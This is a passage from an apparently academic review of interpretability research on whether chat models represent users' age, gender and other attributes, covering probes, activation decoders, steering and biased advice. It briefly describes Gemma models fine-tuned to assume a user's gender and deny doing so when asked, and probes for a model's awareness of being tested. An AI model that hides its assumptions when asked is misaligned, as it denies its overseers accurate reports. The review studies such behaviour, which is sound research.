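### How much a direction depends on its prompt

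*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) varied the prompt systematically, though it studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, rather than user attributes. Researchers look for this awareness by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts that describe ordinary use from its average activations on prompts that announce a test. They then score the model by how well the resulting direction separates new examples.

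Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Two directions computed from the same pair on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

The choice of prompts could also reverse the conclusion about whether larger models score higher. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the pair of prompts, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each pair gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test items, so the differences between pairs are not just noise.

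Noël's two classes have different prompts, so the direction includes the difference between the prompts. A user-attribute probe has the same weakness if its training data state "the user is a child" in one class and "the user is 70" in another. The reading probe uses the same added sentence for every class, so its direction may be more stable.

The wording of the prompt made little difference in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026), which interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning on number puzzles with three different phrases, such as "Final answer:" and "My current best answer is". The activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 across phrases, and the search method's accuracy stayed between 0.944 and 0.946. But the model was already working on the puzzle's answer, while a question about the user's age usually has little to do with the user's request.

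For user attributes, researchers could train a probe using one prompt sentence, test it using several others, such as "The person writing this is probably aged", and compare the directions. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine prompt pairs, even under favorable assumptions. Adding test items barely helps, because the ranking changes with the prompt. Noël recommends reporting the score for every prompt, since an average would hide how much the result depends on the wording.

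## How do the claims hold up on real people's conversations?

Results on real people range from nearly as good as those on synthetic conversations to barely better than guessing. The best results come from Reddit. Chen and colleagues trained gender probes on synthetic conversations and applied them, without retraining, to 3,044 Reddit users who had stated their gender, using five comments from each. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men) of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. The control probe, which has no added sentence about gender, reached 0.70. Their 2025 follow-up reports 89.5 percent for Reddit users' gender, again without retraining.

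This is the best evidence so far that the probes do more than recognize how a language model writes when told to play a woman. Nobody assigned these commenters a persona, and a probe that had learned only the quirks of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat would have scored about 0.5. At least some of what the gender probe learned from synthetic text also separates real women from real men.

The gap between the two probes gives less support to the claim that a user model forms in normal use. The reading probe led by only three points on synthetic conversations, which left little room for a gap, but by 15 on Reddit. Llama-2-Chat may often infer a commenter's gender only when the added sentence calls for it. But the control probe may also be affected more by unfamiliar input, because it reads the end of a Reddit comment, which is seldom a request to a chatbot, while the reading probe always reads the same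 final words it saw in training.

### What Reddit comments give away

The comments come from PANDORA, a collection of 17 million comments by about 10,000 users. In *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) took its gender labels partly from flairs, the short descriptions users give of themselves on a forum, and partly from comments such as "I'm female". If a user's five comments include one like that, the probe only has to detect the user's statement of their gender.

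The topic of the comments could also contribute a lot to a probe's accuracy. Reddit has more than a million forums, each with its own subject, and people choose where to write. Most readers could guess a writer's gender from five comments about pregnancy or beard oil. A probe could do the same by detecting the subject, without representing anything about the writer.

Word choice alone predicts gender well in this data. Gjurković and colleagues trained a linear classifier on word n-grams from a separate set of Reddit users, and it correctly classified about 89.3 percent of the 3,084 PANDORA users whose gender they knew. This figure isn't comparable to the 89.5 percent in the 2025 follow-up, because the classifier was trained on Reddit data and used each user's collected comments, often more than a thousand, instead of five.

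Nobody seems to have published the matching wording floor, which is the score of a word counter trained on the same synthetic conversations as the probe and tested on the same five comments. If that score were 0.60, the reading probe's 0.85 would be good evidence that the language model contributes something.

The n-gram classifier misclassified 14 percent of women and 8 percent of men. Of the misclassified women, 64 percent had reported a "thinking" rather than a "feeling" type on a popular personality test, compared with 47 percent of the correctly classified women. Among men, those misclassified were less likely to have reported a thinking type than those classified correctly. The classifier had learned how women and men typically write, and it mislabeled people who wrote differently. A probe with an accuracy of 0.85 could be relying on typical writing patterns too.

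### Nineteen people with a dashboard

Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on live conversations, in a study of 19 people using the TalkTuner dashboard. After six turns, the probes' readings were right 78 percent of the time. However, the participants were so alike that answering "adult", "college or beyond" and "female" for every one of them would have been right about 86 percent of the time. Choosing those answers requires knowing the group's makeup in advance, so the probes' lower score doesn't mean they failed. But a study of such similar people can't show whether the probes distinguish between different users.

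Accuracy averaged 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance. It could also come from a default toward "male" like the one in *What gives you away*, which by itself makes a probe more accurate on men. The individual errors are more informative. The dashboard classified women as men when they talked about camping, and in one case after a user wrote "I don't own any dresses". A person would probably guess from that sentence that the writer is a woman, since few men would mention it.

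### Probes trained on real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough test on real chatbot conversations. Three of its four authors also wrote *Reading Between the Prompts*, which found that models inferred attributes from stereotyped cues in synthetic conversations. The newer paper uses two collections of real conversations, labeled with attributes the users reported themselves.

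PRISM contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants chose their subject freely in 3,113 of them. In the rest, the organizers asked participants to discuss their values or something controversial. The conversations are short, averaging 3.4 turns according to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025).

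The researchers took 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States from the Community Alignment Dataset. In three quarters of these, the participant started with one of 560 ready-made prompts.

Unlike the synthetic data, these collections keep the conversations in which the user's background doesn't show. One participant received an opening question about how to get to the Uffizi Gallery in Florence, then asked which artworks to see and how long a visit takes. These questions seem to reveal little or nothing about the person's age or gender.

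Neplenbroek and colleagues trained linear probes on real conversations, using the last token at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. A mismatch between synthetic and real text therefore can't explain a low score. They scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the probe finds with the share of the probe's predictions for that class that are right. Because every class counts equally, a probe that ignores rare groups scores poorly.

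Probes could decode these attributes from real conversations, but only weakly. With all classes included, the best macro F1 scores were around 0.40. For probes trained on two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 0.50, the best scores were around 0.70. Except for education level in PRISM, probes in some of the later layers beat both random guessing and always naming the largest group.

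Several of the two-group comparisons were easy, such as telling 18- to 24-year-olds from people over 55. The probes did best on English proficiency, which shows in a person's writing on any subject.

Even these scores may be a little too high. PRISM has about six conversations per participant, and the Community Alignment Dataset has about 22. The paper doesn't mention splitting the data by person, so the same people may have supplied both training and test conversations. A probe could then score higher by recognizing a particular person's habits.

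### Asking a stronger model

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to pick the user's group for seven attributes in each PRISM conversation. They switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computation. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused for the others, which were mostly about controversial subjects. The scores here are micro-averaged F1, which equals plain accuracy when every conversation gets exactly one label:

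| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the largest group | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. It predicted "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often, and it never predicted that a user was 55 or older.

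The baseline is hard for Kimi to beat because always naming the largest group requires knowing which group is largest. Most PRISM participants have a university degree, but Kimi was not told this. It often guessed the middle level of education, which is reasonable for a stranger but wrong for most of this sample. Scoring below the baseline therefore shows that Kimi's guesses would be of little practical use here, but not that it extracted nothing from the text. Telling Kimi the make-up of the sample would be a simple way to test whether it had picked up any information.

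The comparison also doesn't show that the probes did better than Kimi, because the two were scored on different measures. On macro F1, the probes beat a baseline that always names the largest group, but with three groups that baseline can't score above 0.33. The same baseline scores between 50 and 73 on Kimi's measure.

### Does the model miss the attribute, or is it not in the text?

How good a probe's score is depends on how many conversations reveal the user's attribute. With two equally common groups, 0.70 is the best possible score if only 40 percent of conversations reveal the user's group. If 90 percent do, the best possible score is 0.95, and a probe that scores 0.70 achieves less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not estimate the best possible score, so their results are consistent with either case.

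It is probably low, because the conversations are short and most of those in the Community Alignment Dataset began with a question the participant didn't write. Participants in that dataset were also told to stay anonymous and leave out identifying information, and the release of PRISM omits such information too. People using a chatbot at home are given no such instruction.

Longer chat records reveal more about users. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their demographics and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer gender, age bracket and country from the rest. For gender, the model reached a weighted F1 (the average of each class's F1 score, weighted by class size) of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a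 classifier using simple text features and 0.52 for always answering "male". For age, it scored 0.51, barely above the simple classifier's 0.48.

Explicit statements were rare to begin with. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, but only roughly one message in 1,000 was mainly about the user's gender, and one in 200 about their age.

For the typical user, the first 5 percent of the history was enough for a correct and stable answer about gender. For someone with 1,000 messages, that is 50 messages, far more than a PRISM conversation contains. The figure also overstates the model's ability, because a model that assumes every user is a man will be right about the men from the start. Llama correctly identified 89 percent of the men but only 50 percent of the women, and its explanations often cited technical subjects as a reason to answer "male". It did not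 get the age right for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

The same study gives some evidence that accuracy depends on the model as well as the text. On a sample of 100 users, Llama 3.3 70B got gender right 76 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 62 percent, with similar gaps for age and country. Men made up 66 percent of the whole group, so the smaller model did no better than always answering "male". The sample is small, and a model may encode information that doesn't show up in its answers. Still, the larger model used cues that the smaller one did not use in its answers, and the smaller one is among the two that Neplenbroek and colleagues probed.

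Neplenbroek and colleagues' placement of their probes may also have weakened their results, since a model that retrieves an attribute only when it is needed may not encode it at the last token. The 15-point gap on Reddit suggests that adding a question can make a large difference. The researchers could easily repeat their probes with such a question.

For a single short conversation, the low scores seem more likely to be due mainly to missing cues, and partly to the small size of the probed models. Researchers could test this by giving the same conversations to human readers, a strong model that is also told the make-up of the sample, and a text classifier trained on the same labels. The best of the three scores would be a lower bound on the highest score possible from the text. If it were also about 0.70, the probes would be doing about as well as anyone can.

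### What changes the advice

A model that can't tell its users' groups apart might still treat them differently. Kearney, Binns and Gal had placed PRISM conversations before high-stakes questions and found, for example, that non-white users got lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test on both datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and measured how large the differences were. They used 50 questions in each of five areas: salary, government benefits, medicine, law and politics. A typical salary question is what pay to request when offered a job as a public relations specialist in Washington.

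Many differences between groups were statistically significant, but with thousands of conversations, even small differences can be. Where salary differed significantly, the gap between the groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, these gaps averaged 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, or about one question in 50 at most. However, the average recommended salary differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

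The contrast between $342 and $20,000 exaggerates how little groups matter, because it compares an average gap between group means with the most extreme pair of individuals. Averages over hundreds of people always lie closer together than the extremes. A fairer comparison asks how much two users' recommendations typically differ when they share a group, a topic, both or neither. These are the results for Gemma on PRISM:

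| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two users who share a topic and a group typically differ by $1,483. Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, while changing the group adds $4 to $25. Topic matters more than group, but most of the variation on PRISM comes from neither. The topics are 22 broad clusters of opening messages, which leave 30 percent of the conversations unassigned. A finer division would probably account for more of the variation.

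The researchers also used regression to predict each conversation's average recommendation from its topic, the user's demographics, and many language features, such as emotion, politeness and readability. On the Community Alignment Dataset, where each ready-made opening prompt counts as its own topic, the regression explained 78 percent of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Luxury travel as a topic predicted higher recommended salaries, while budgets and job searches predicted lower ones.

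Topics were usually the strongest predictors on PRISM too. An exception was Qwen's answers to political questions, where the largest demographic coefficient was 0.15 and the largest topic coefficient was 0.01.

### Topic as a stand-in for the group

Conversation topics vary between groups because people choose what to talk about. Younger PRISM participants talked about job searches more often, and the models recommended lower salaries after such conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues think this helps explain why younger users got slightly lower salary recommendations on average. Similarly, participants in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and after conversations about pets, the models more often recommended seeing a doctor for the same symptoms.

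To measure how much topic acts as a proxy for demographic group, the researchers ran the regressions with and without topic. Adding it reduced the influence of the demographic features by a median of 15 percent, averaged across models, areas and datasets. By this measure, the group effects, though small, mostly remained.

The 15 percent drop is also hard to interpret. It averages drops of about 9 percent on PRISM and 21 percent on the Community Alignment Dataset. If topic mattered because groups choose different subjects, the drop should be larger on PRISM, where participants had more choice. Most Community Alignment conversations opened with a random prompt, which should break the link between group and topic.

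The method may be responsible for part of the drop. The regression, called ElasticNet, chooses its coefficients β to minimize

squared prediction errors + λ₁ × (sum of |β|) + λ₂ × (sum of β²)

The last two terms penalize large coefficients, and their strengths, λ₁ and λ₂, are chosen separately for each regression. Adding hundreds of informative topic features can change λ₁ and λ₂ and so shrink the demographic coefficients, even if topic and group are unrelated. Rerunning the regression with the topics shuffled among conversations would show how much of the drop depends on what people talked about.

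Other evidence suggests that a real conversation affects a model differently from a statement of the user's group. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed users' demographics through names, explicit statements or PRISM conversations, and the models' behavior depended on the method. If all three led the model to the same belief about the user, they should have had similar effects. But the researchers didn't control the topics of the PRISM conversations, so topic may account for some of the difference.

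Neplenbroek and colleagues told Llama and Qwen to reflect on possible biases and keep their advice fair to every group. The number of significant group differences fell from 16 to 9 for political questions but stayed at 18 for salary. The salary result would make sense if a conversation about job hunting lowers the recommended salary without the model classifying the user, though models often fail to follow such instructions for other reasons.

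The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. The conversations are all in English, and the demographic categories are mostly American. The participants came through data-labeling platforms and may not have talked to the chatbots as they would at home. The high-stakes questions also didn't arise from the conversations. People who have just discussed a trip to Florence seldom go on to ask about a public relations job in Washington, and when people do ask for salary advice, their earlier messages are more likely to contain relevant facts about them.

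The differences in advice can still harm users. If young people talk about job searches more often and get lower salary recommendations as a result, they are worse off whether or not the chatbot has estimated anyone's age. But because the same gap could arise with or without an age estimate, unequal advice to different groups is not by itself evidence of a user model.

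## Should a probe match the real user or the model's belief?

In Chen and colleagues' user study, the dashboard's probe classified one man as female, and the chatbot recommended dresses to him. The probe was wrong about the man's gender but may have been right about the chatbot's belief, since a chatbot that represented the user as a woman would be likely to recommend dresses. A reading of "male" would have counted as correct when scored against his actual gender, but it would not have explained the recommendation.

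A model can be wrong about its user, and a probe that reads the model's belief perfectly will then be wrong too. If the model is right about 70 users in 100, that probe scores 70 percent against the true labels. A probe trained on the true labels might score 80 percent by using cues that the activations carry but that the model never combined into a conclusion. Accuracy against true labels is the usual measure, so the second probe would look better even though it is a worse guide to what the model believes about the user. The model's errors about users are another possible reason for the low scores in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, whose probes had to match what users reported about themselves.

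A probe should match the user's true label if the concern is that activations expose private details. For claims about a user model, it should match the model's belief, as *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* also argues. Researchers can't look up that belief in a survey, so they have to infer it from what the model writes.

### Measuring what the replies presuppose

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) proposed inferring a model's belief about a user from its replies to follow-up questions. They call the attribute value that these replies presuppose the model's revealed belief. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, a reply in euros presupposes that the user lives in the eurozone.

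To measure it, they add a follow-up question to the conversation, choosing one whose answer should depend on the attribute, such as where to renew a driver's license. They sample several replies and give each to a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, which acts as judge. The judge picks the attribute value that the assistant assumed from a list that includes "none of the above". Because the order of the options can sway the judge, they repeat the question with the options shuffled:

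p(a) = average of the judge's probability for value a, over all replies and option orders

The value with the highest p is the revealed belief. A proposed reader of the user model must meet two criteria. *Consistency* means its output matches the revealed belief. *Control* means that when researchers change the activations to switch the output from, for example, "female" to "male", the model's replies change to match. Without control, the reader might be detecting something that accompanies the behavior but doesn't cause it.

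Choi and colleagues concede that these criteria don't single out one representation, and they doubt that a "true" one is always well defined. They settle for predicting what the model will do, including after interventions. That aim is sensible, but achieving it wouldn't establish the trait claim. If the model lists 1950s songs only because it links them to the words "transistor radio", a judge may well still infer "older adult" from the list. The judge also receives the user's message with the reply, so its answer could partly depend on the user's own words. Giving it only the reply would test this.

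### Three datasets and a decoder

They used three datasets, shown here with the numbers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Dataset | How the attribute reaches the model | Attributes | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | A system prompt states or implies it, and the user asks something that depends on it | 80 | 78,964 of 399,232, where the revealed belief matches the system prompt |
| SelfDescribe | Model-written users describe themselves in stereotyped terms without naming it | 4 | 2,666 of 4,000, where the revealed belief matches the intended value |
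| PRISM (real conversations) | Whatever the user happened to write | Gender | Those where two follow-up questions reveal the same gender, right or wrong |

In a typical SynthSys example, the model is told that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day.

Choi and colleagues used a method called LatentQA instead of a linear probe. They trained a decoder, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "What does the model believe is the user's gender?" The researchers overwrite the placeholders' vectors with activations from the conversation. They fine-tuned the decoder on several hundred thousand questions and answers based on SynthSys.

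A probe outputs only the classes it was trained on, but a decoder can be asked about new attributes. To test this, the decoder's training excluded six attributes, including gender and age group. For attributes outside its training, the decoder did about as well as, or better than, asking the model outright on most of the test data.

### The results on real conversations

SynthSys and SelfDescribe can't show whether a decoder follows the model's belief or the truth, because the filter keeps only cases where the two agree. On PRISM, the remaining dataset, the 8B model's decoder matched users' stated gender 61 percent of the time and the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time. Asking the model directly matched stated gender 56 percent of the time.

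If both figures come from the same conversations, the 12-point gap means the model's revealed belief was wrong for at least 12 percent of users. The decoder therefore matched the model's belief for some of those users, as a probe for beliefs should.

Judging the 73 percent match rate requires knowing how often the revealed belief was "male", because a decoder that always answered "male" would be right in all of those cases. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Better Activation Oracles* how badly accuracy can mislead when a decoder has a default answer. One of their decoders answered "No" to most yes-or-no questions and had an accuracy of 0.50, but its AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples, was 0.83. An AUC for the gender decoder would remove this ambiguity.

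The decoder for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct matched users' stated gender 47 percent of the time. When asked directly, the model scored 26 percent with free-form answers and 6 percent with multiple-choice options. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. A score of 6 percent is far below guessing, so the model was probably declining to answer or choosing options that were almost never right, and beating that score is weak evidence that the decoder is accurate. Always naming the largest gender group would be right for about half of PRISM's conversations, so the decoder did no better than a constant answer. It might still have matched the model's mistaken beliefs, but the researchers found no follow-up question that could measure those beliefs in the 70B model.

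### Is the belief label what made the difference?

Choi and colleagues also report that their decoder predicted the model's revealed belief on PRISM better than a linear probe trained on users' true gender. They consider this important because researchers commonly train probes on true labels.

The comparison changes several things at once, though. The decoder is a whole language model that received activations from every token of the user's last message, while the probe is linear and received activations from only the five tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, at one middle layer. The researchers acknowledge that the probe had much less information, but point out that it had the advantage of training on PRISM itself, while the decoder had seen only synthetic examples. Comparing two linear probes with the same inputs, one trained on true gender and the other on revealed belief,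 would isolate the effect of the label. The researchers trained both kinds, but based their conclusion on the comparison with the decoder.

Two further experiments suggest that the belief label matters less than it seems. In one, a decoder was trained on SynthSys without filtering out the cases where the model's behavior didn't match the system prompt. It generally read attributes about as well as the decoder trained on filtered data, or somewhat worse, and was almost as good at control. Part of the drop in performance may come from low-quality examples that the filter would have removed.

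In the other, they used an older LatentQA training set, which contains questions about the assistant's instructions and personality and was not designed around beliefs about users. The resulting decoder did about as well on PRISM and was close to perfect on SelfDescribe, but was worse at control. So a decoder can predict revealed beliefs without being trained on them.

### Reading well and steering badly

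To test whether they could control the model's behavior, Choi and colleagues adjusted its activations on messages from SelfDescribe in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to name a different attribute value. They then ran the model with the altered activations and checked its replies.

The outcome depended on what the decoder read. A decoder that read the residual stream at every layer could change the model's replies for most pairs of values. A decoder that read only layer 15 was about as accurate, and its own answers switched just as readily, but the model's replies changed much less. A third decoder, which read the vectors that attention uses to find and copy earlier information instead of the residual stream, was also accurate but poor at changing the model's replies.

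Three decoders with similar reading accuracy thus differed greatly in their effect on the model. For the two that steered badly, the changes to the activations altered the decoder's answer without altering much of what the model relied on. This is the study's strongest argument for testing control separately from reading accuracy. As the activations changed, even the decoder that read every layer followed the model's behavior less closely for other attributes than for gender.

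The researchers also made edits without using the decoder. Using a method that traces which neurons contribute to an output, they identified 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They strengthened one country's neurons while the model processed messages that suggested another country. The model became more likely to name the country whose neurons were strengthened in a biography of the user, and the decoder's answer shifted toward that country too, although the researchers had never trained it on such edits. This time the decoder that read only layer 15 did as well as the one that read every layer.

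The user's text stayed the same, so the decoder must have responded to the activations. But neurons that promote "France" could make activations resemble those produced by text about France, whether or not the model assigns a nationality to anyone.

### Follow-up questions with answers of their own

A follow-up question can have a default answer that has little to do with the user. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user after a PRISM conversation, the main character was almost always female. The character's gender is therefore very little evidence of the user's gender, since it reflects the kind of story the model tends to write.

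SynthSys has a safeguard against such defaults. The researchers first measure the probability of each value with an empty system prompt, and keep an example only if

p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01

If a model assumes that 90 percent of users are American, an example with a system prompt about an American passes only if the prompt raises that figure above 91 percent. However, the researchers sampled only two replies per prompt, so an example could clear this small margin by chance.

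For PRISM, the study found only two questions without a strong default, both for gender and the 8B model. One asks for a Wikipedia infobox about the user, and the other for an obituary. It found none for age, region, employment or marital status, so it compared the decoder with users' self-reports for those attributes. The study could therefore measure revealed belief, its central idea, on real conversations only for gender in the 8B model.

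The filter kept a conversation only if the infobox and the obituary gave the same gender. This removes cases where the answer depends on which question is asked, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by both questions, which is possible because both ask for a short biography. The filter also excludes conversations in which the model has no settled view of the user's gender, which may be common when the text reveals little. The 73 percent figure applies only to conversations where the two answers agree, and doesn't show how common those are.

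The model's default also depends on how researchers ask. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* asked the same 8B model multiple-choice questions about the user, with the options shuffled. Across the paper's real conversations, the average user according to the model was male, European and middle-income, though the model wasn't confident about any of these. The paper attributes this default partly to the conversations it used. Still, the default user was a woman when researchers used stories and a man when they used multiple-choice questions. When a conversation contains little evidence of the user's gender, the model may have no belief about it for either method to find.

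The same paper acknowledges that beliefs may depend on how researchers elicit them. It did not compare its method with the decoder, because that would have meant training a new decoder for every model and dataset. This should no longer be an obstacle for Llama-3.1-8B, since Transluce has released its trained decoders. A useful comparison would measure the beliefs with several kinds of question and check whether the decoder predicts the results for every kind or only for the kind it resembles.

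### Does the decoder read a belief or form its own?

Because a decoder is itself a language model, it could recover the user's words from the activations and make its own guess about who wrote them. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion and say it makes such decoders hard to evaluate.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the possibility by asking LatentQA decoders general-knowledge questions, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder answered 64 percent correctly, the same share as the ordinary model answering from the text alone. On a second model, the decoder answered 61 percent correctly, compared with 68 percent from the text alone. They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were at least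 as accurate as the decoder's on four of the six kinds of question.

The researchers also invented people and trained a model on their biographies. When the people's countries fitted their names, the decoder named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries and trained the model on the new biographies, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3 percent. Its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, so they were evidently based on the names. The low score could also mean that the learned facts were hard to extract from those activations, since a linear probe did poorly in a related experiment.

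This matters for user attributes because Choi and colleagues built their decoder from a copy of the model whose activations it reads. If the decoder recovered the user's words and guessed the gender from them, it would usually make the same guess as the model, mistakes included, and so match the revealed belief without having read a belief. The direct questions are a partial control, since the model answers them from the text, but chatbots may decline to guess someone's gender. A better control would be a second copy of the model, trained on the same questions and answers but given the user's messages instead of the activations. If this copy also predicted 73 percent of the revealed beliefs, the activations would have added nothing.

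The leak is clearest in the training data, SynthSys, which states the user's attribute in the system prompt. A decoder could therefore learn to recover that statement. Choi and colleagues call these prompts somewhat unrealistic but effective for training. To prevent such shortcuts, they gave the decoder only activations from the user's message, but attention can copy information from the system prompt into those later positions. Their tests on SelfDescribe and PRISM are better evidence against the shortcut, because the decoder still works when no system prompt states the attribute. These tests show that the decoder does more than recover a stated attribute, but it could still be inferring the attribute from the user's words.

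One experiment rules out the user's words as the source of a decoder's answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider mix of tasks and applied them to versions of Gemma-2-9B. Other researchers had fine-tuned these versions to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny doing so when asked. The prompts contained no hint of the gender, yet the decoder identified it more accurately than the best earlier methods that used the model's internals. So a decoder can report an assumption about the user that exists only in the model being decoded. But this assumption was the same in every conversation and came from fine-tuning, which may make it much easier to detect than a guess the model makes from a few messages.

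Researchers could combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a model to reverse a familiar association, for example so that it treats users who mention camping as women, and leaving the decoder unchanged. If the decoder then output "female" for campers, it would be reading the model's belief, and if it output "male", it would be relying on its own association between camping and men.

### Passing the belief through sixteen concepts

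*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, makes the decoder's evidence easier to inspect. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts and passes only those to the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the question can't influence which concepts it selects. The researchers trained both parts to predict web text, then fine-tuned the decoder on 78 of the 80 SynthSys attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age.

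With at least 36 million tokens of web text, a decoder that read only the encoder's sixteen concepts per token was about as accurate as one that read the full residual stream. Accuracy was poor when the researchers replaced the encoder with concepts learned separately by a standard method that only reconstructs activations.

In one example, the system prompt says that the user is a woman, and the user asks what might help with brain fog. The user's message doesn't mention gender, but the concepts active there include one described as words such as "her", "girl" and "she". In another example, the system prompt mentions male genetic predispositions, and the user asks about hormones. Huang and colleagues list the names "Jeff" and "Luis" as the relevant concepts.

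These examples confirm that information from the system prompt reaches the user's message, where the decoder can read it. A model might represent a male user partly through men's names, but the automatically written descriptions are rough and don't link the concept to the user. The evaluation also used only SynthSys, where the model has been told the user's attributes. Running the encoder on PRISM conversations in which the revealed belief is wrong would be more informative, because the active concepts might show which of the user's words misled the model.

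## Does steering show that the model uses the attribute?

A probe or decoder that predicts a model's behavior may still be reading something that the behavior doesn't depend on. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* found that networks encoded grammatical properties their task didn't need, and that probes detected these properties almost equally well whether or not the task needed them. A probe told past from present tense in 82.8 percent of new sentences when the network had been trained only on past-tense examples, and in 82.9 percent when it had been trained on ordinary examples, where tense varied.

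Much of this information came from the networks' word vectors, which were pretrained on a large body of text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, where chance is 50. In a separate experiment on artificial data, networks with fewer internal units retained less irrelevant information. A chatbot has had much more general training and has thousands of numbers per token, so it has plenty of room for information it doesn't use.

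### The steering test

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues tested for use by changing the model's activations and checking what it wrote. Steering replaces the residual stream x with

x + N·v

where v is the direction given by the probe's weights and N sets the strength of the push. They used a strength of 8 in layers 20 to 29, having chosen these values on a few other questions, and repeated the push until the reply was complete.

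Each attribute had 30 test questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered every question twice, steered once toward each of two contrasting groups: older adult and adolescent, female and male, college and some schooling, or upper and lower class. GPT-4 then picked which of the two replies was more targeted to a named group. Steering succeeded if GPT-4 picked the reply steered toward that group, so guessing would give a success rate of 0.50.

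| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Steering changed some answers markedly. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the model at first gave both direct and connecting flights as options. After steering toward lower socioeconomic status, its answer stated that there were no direct flights. In the user study, a participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set socioeconomic status to "low" on the dashboard and got an eight-day itinerary.

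### Why the better reader steers worse

For all four attributes, the reading probe was more accurate than the control probe at reading the attribute but worse at steering. Over the 120 questions, steering failed 15 times with the reading probes and 3 times with the control probes. That overall difference is probably not due to chance, though the difference for any single attribute could be.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes benefited from training on many different requests, while the reading probes' activations all came from the task of naming the attribute. The position of the activations used for training may also matter. Steering changes activations at the end of the user's message and during the reply. The control probes were trained on activations from the end of the user's message, but the reading probes' directions come from the end of an added sentence that is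 absent during steering.

Even without a difference in position, the best direction for reading need not be the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions computed from the same activations:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, the average activation of one class minus that of the other, Σ describes how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference, but as λ gets small, w gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a class.

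Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are only two numbers and they are unrelated. Older adults exceed younger ones by 2 on the first number and by 1 on the second, and the variance within each group is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With λ at zero, the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4, so the probe weights the second number eight times as heavily, although the groups differ more on the first. A push along these weights mostly changes the second number, so if the replies depend on the first, they will change little.

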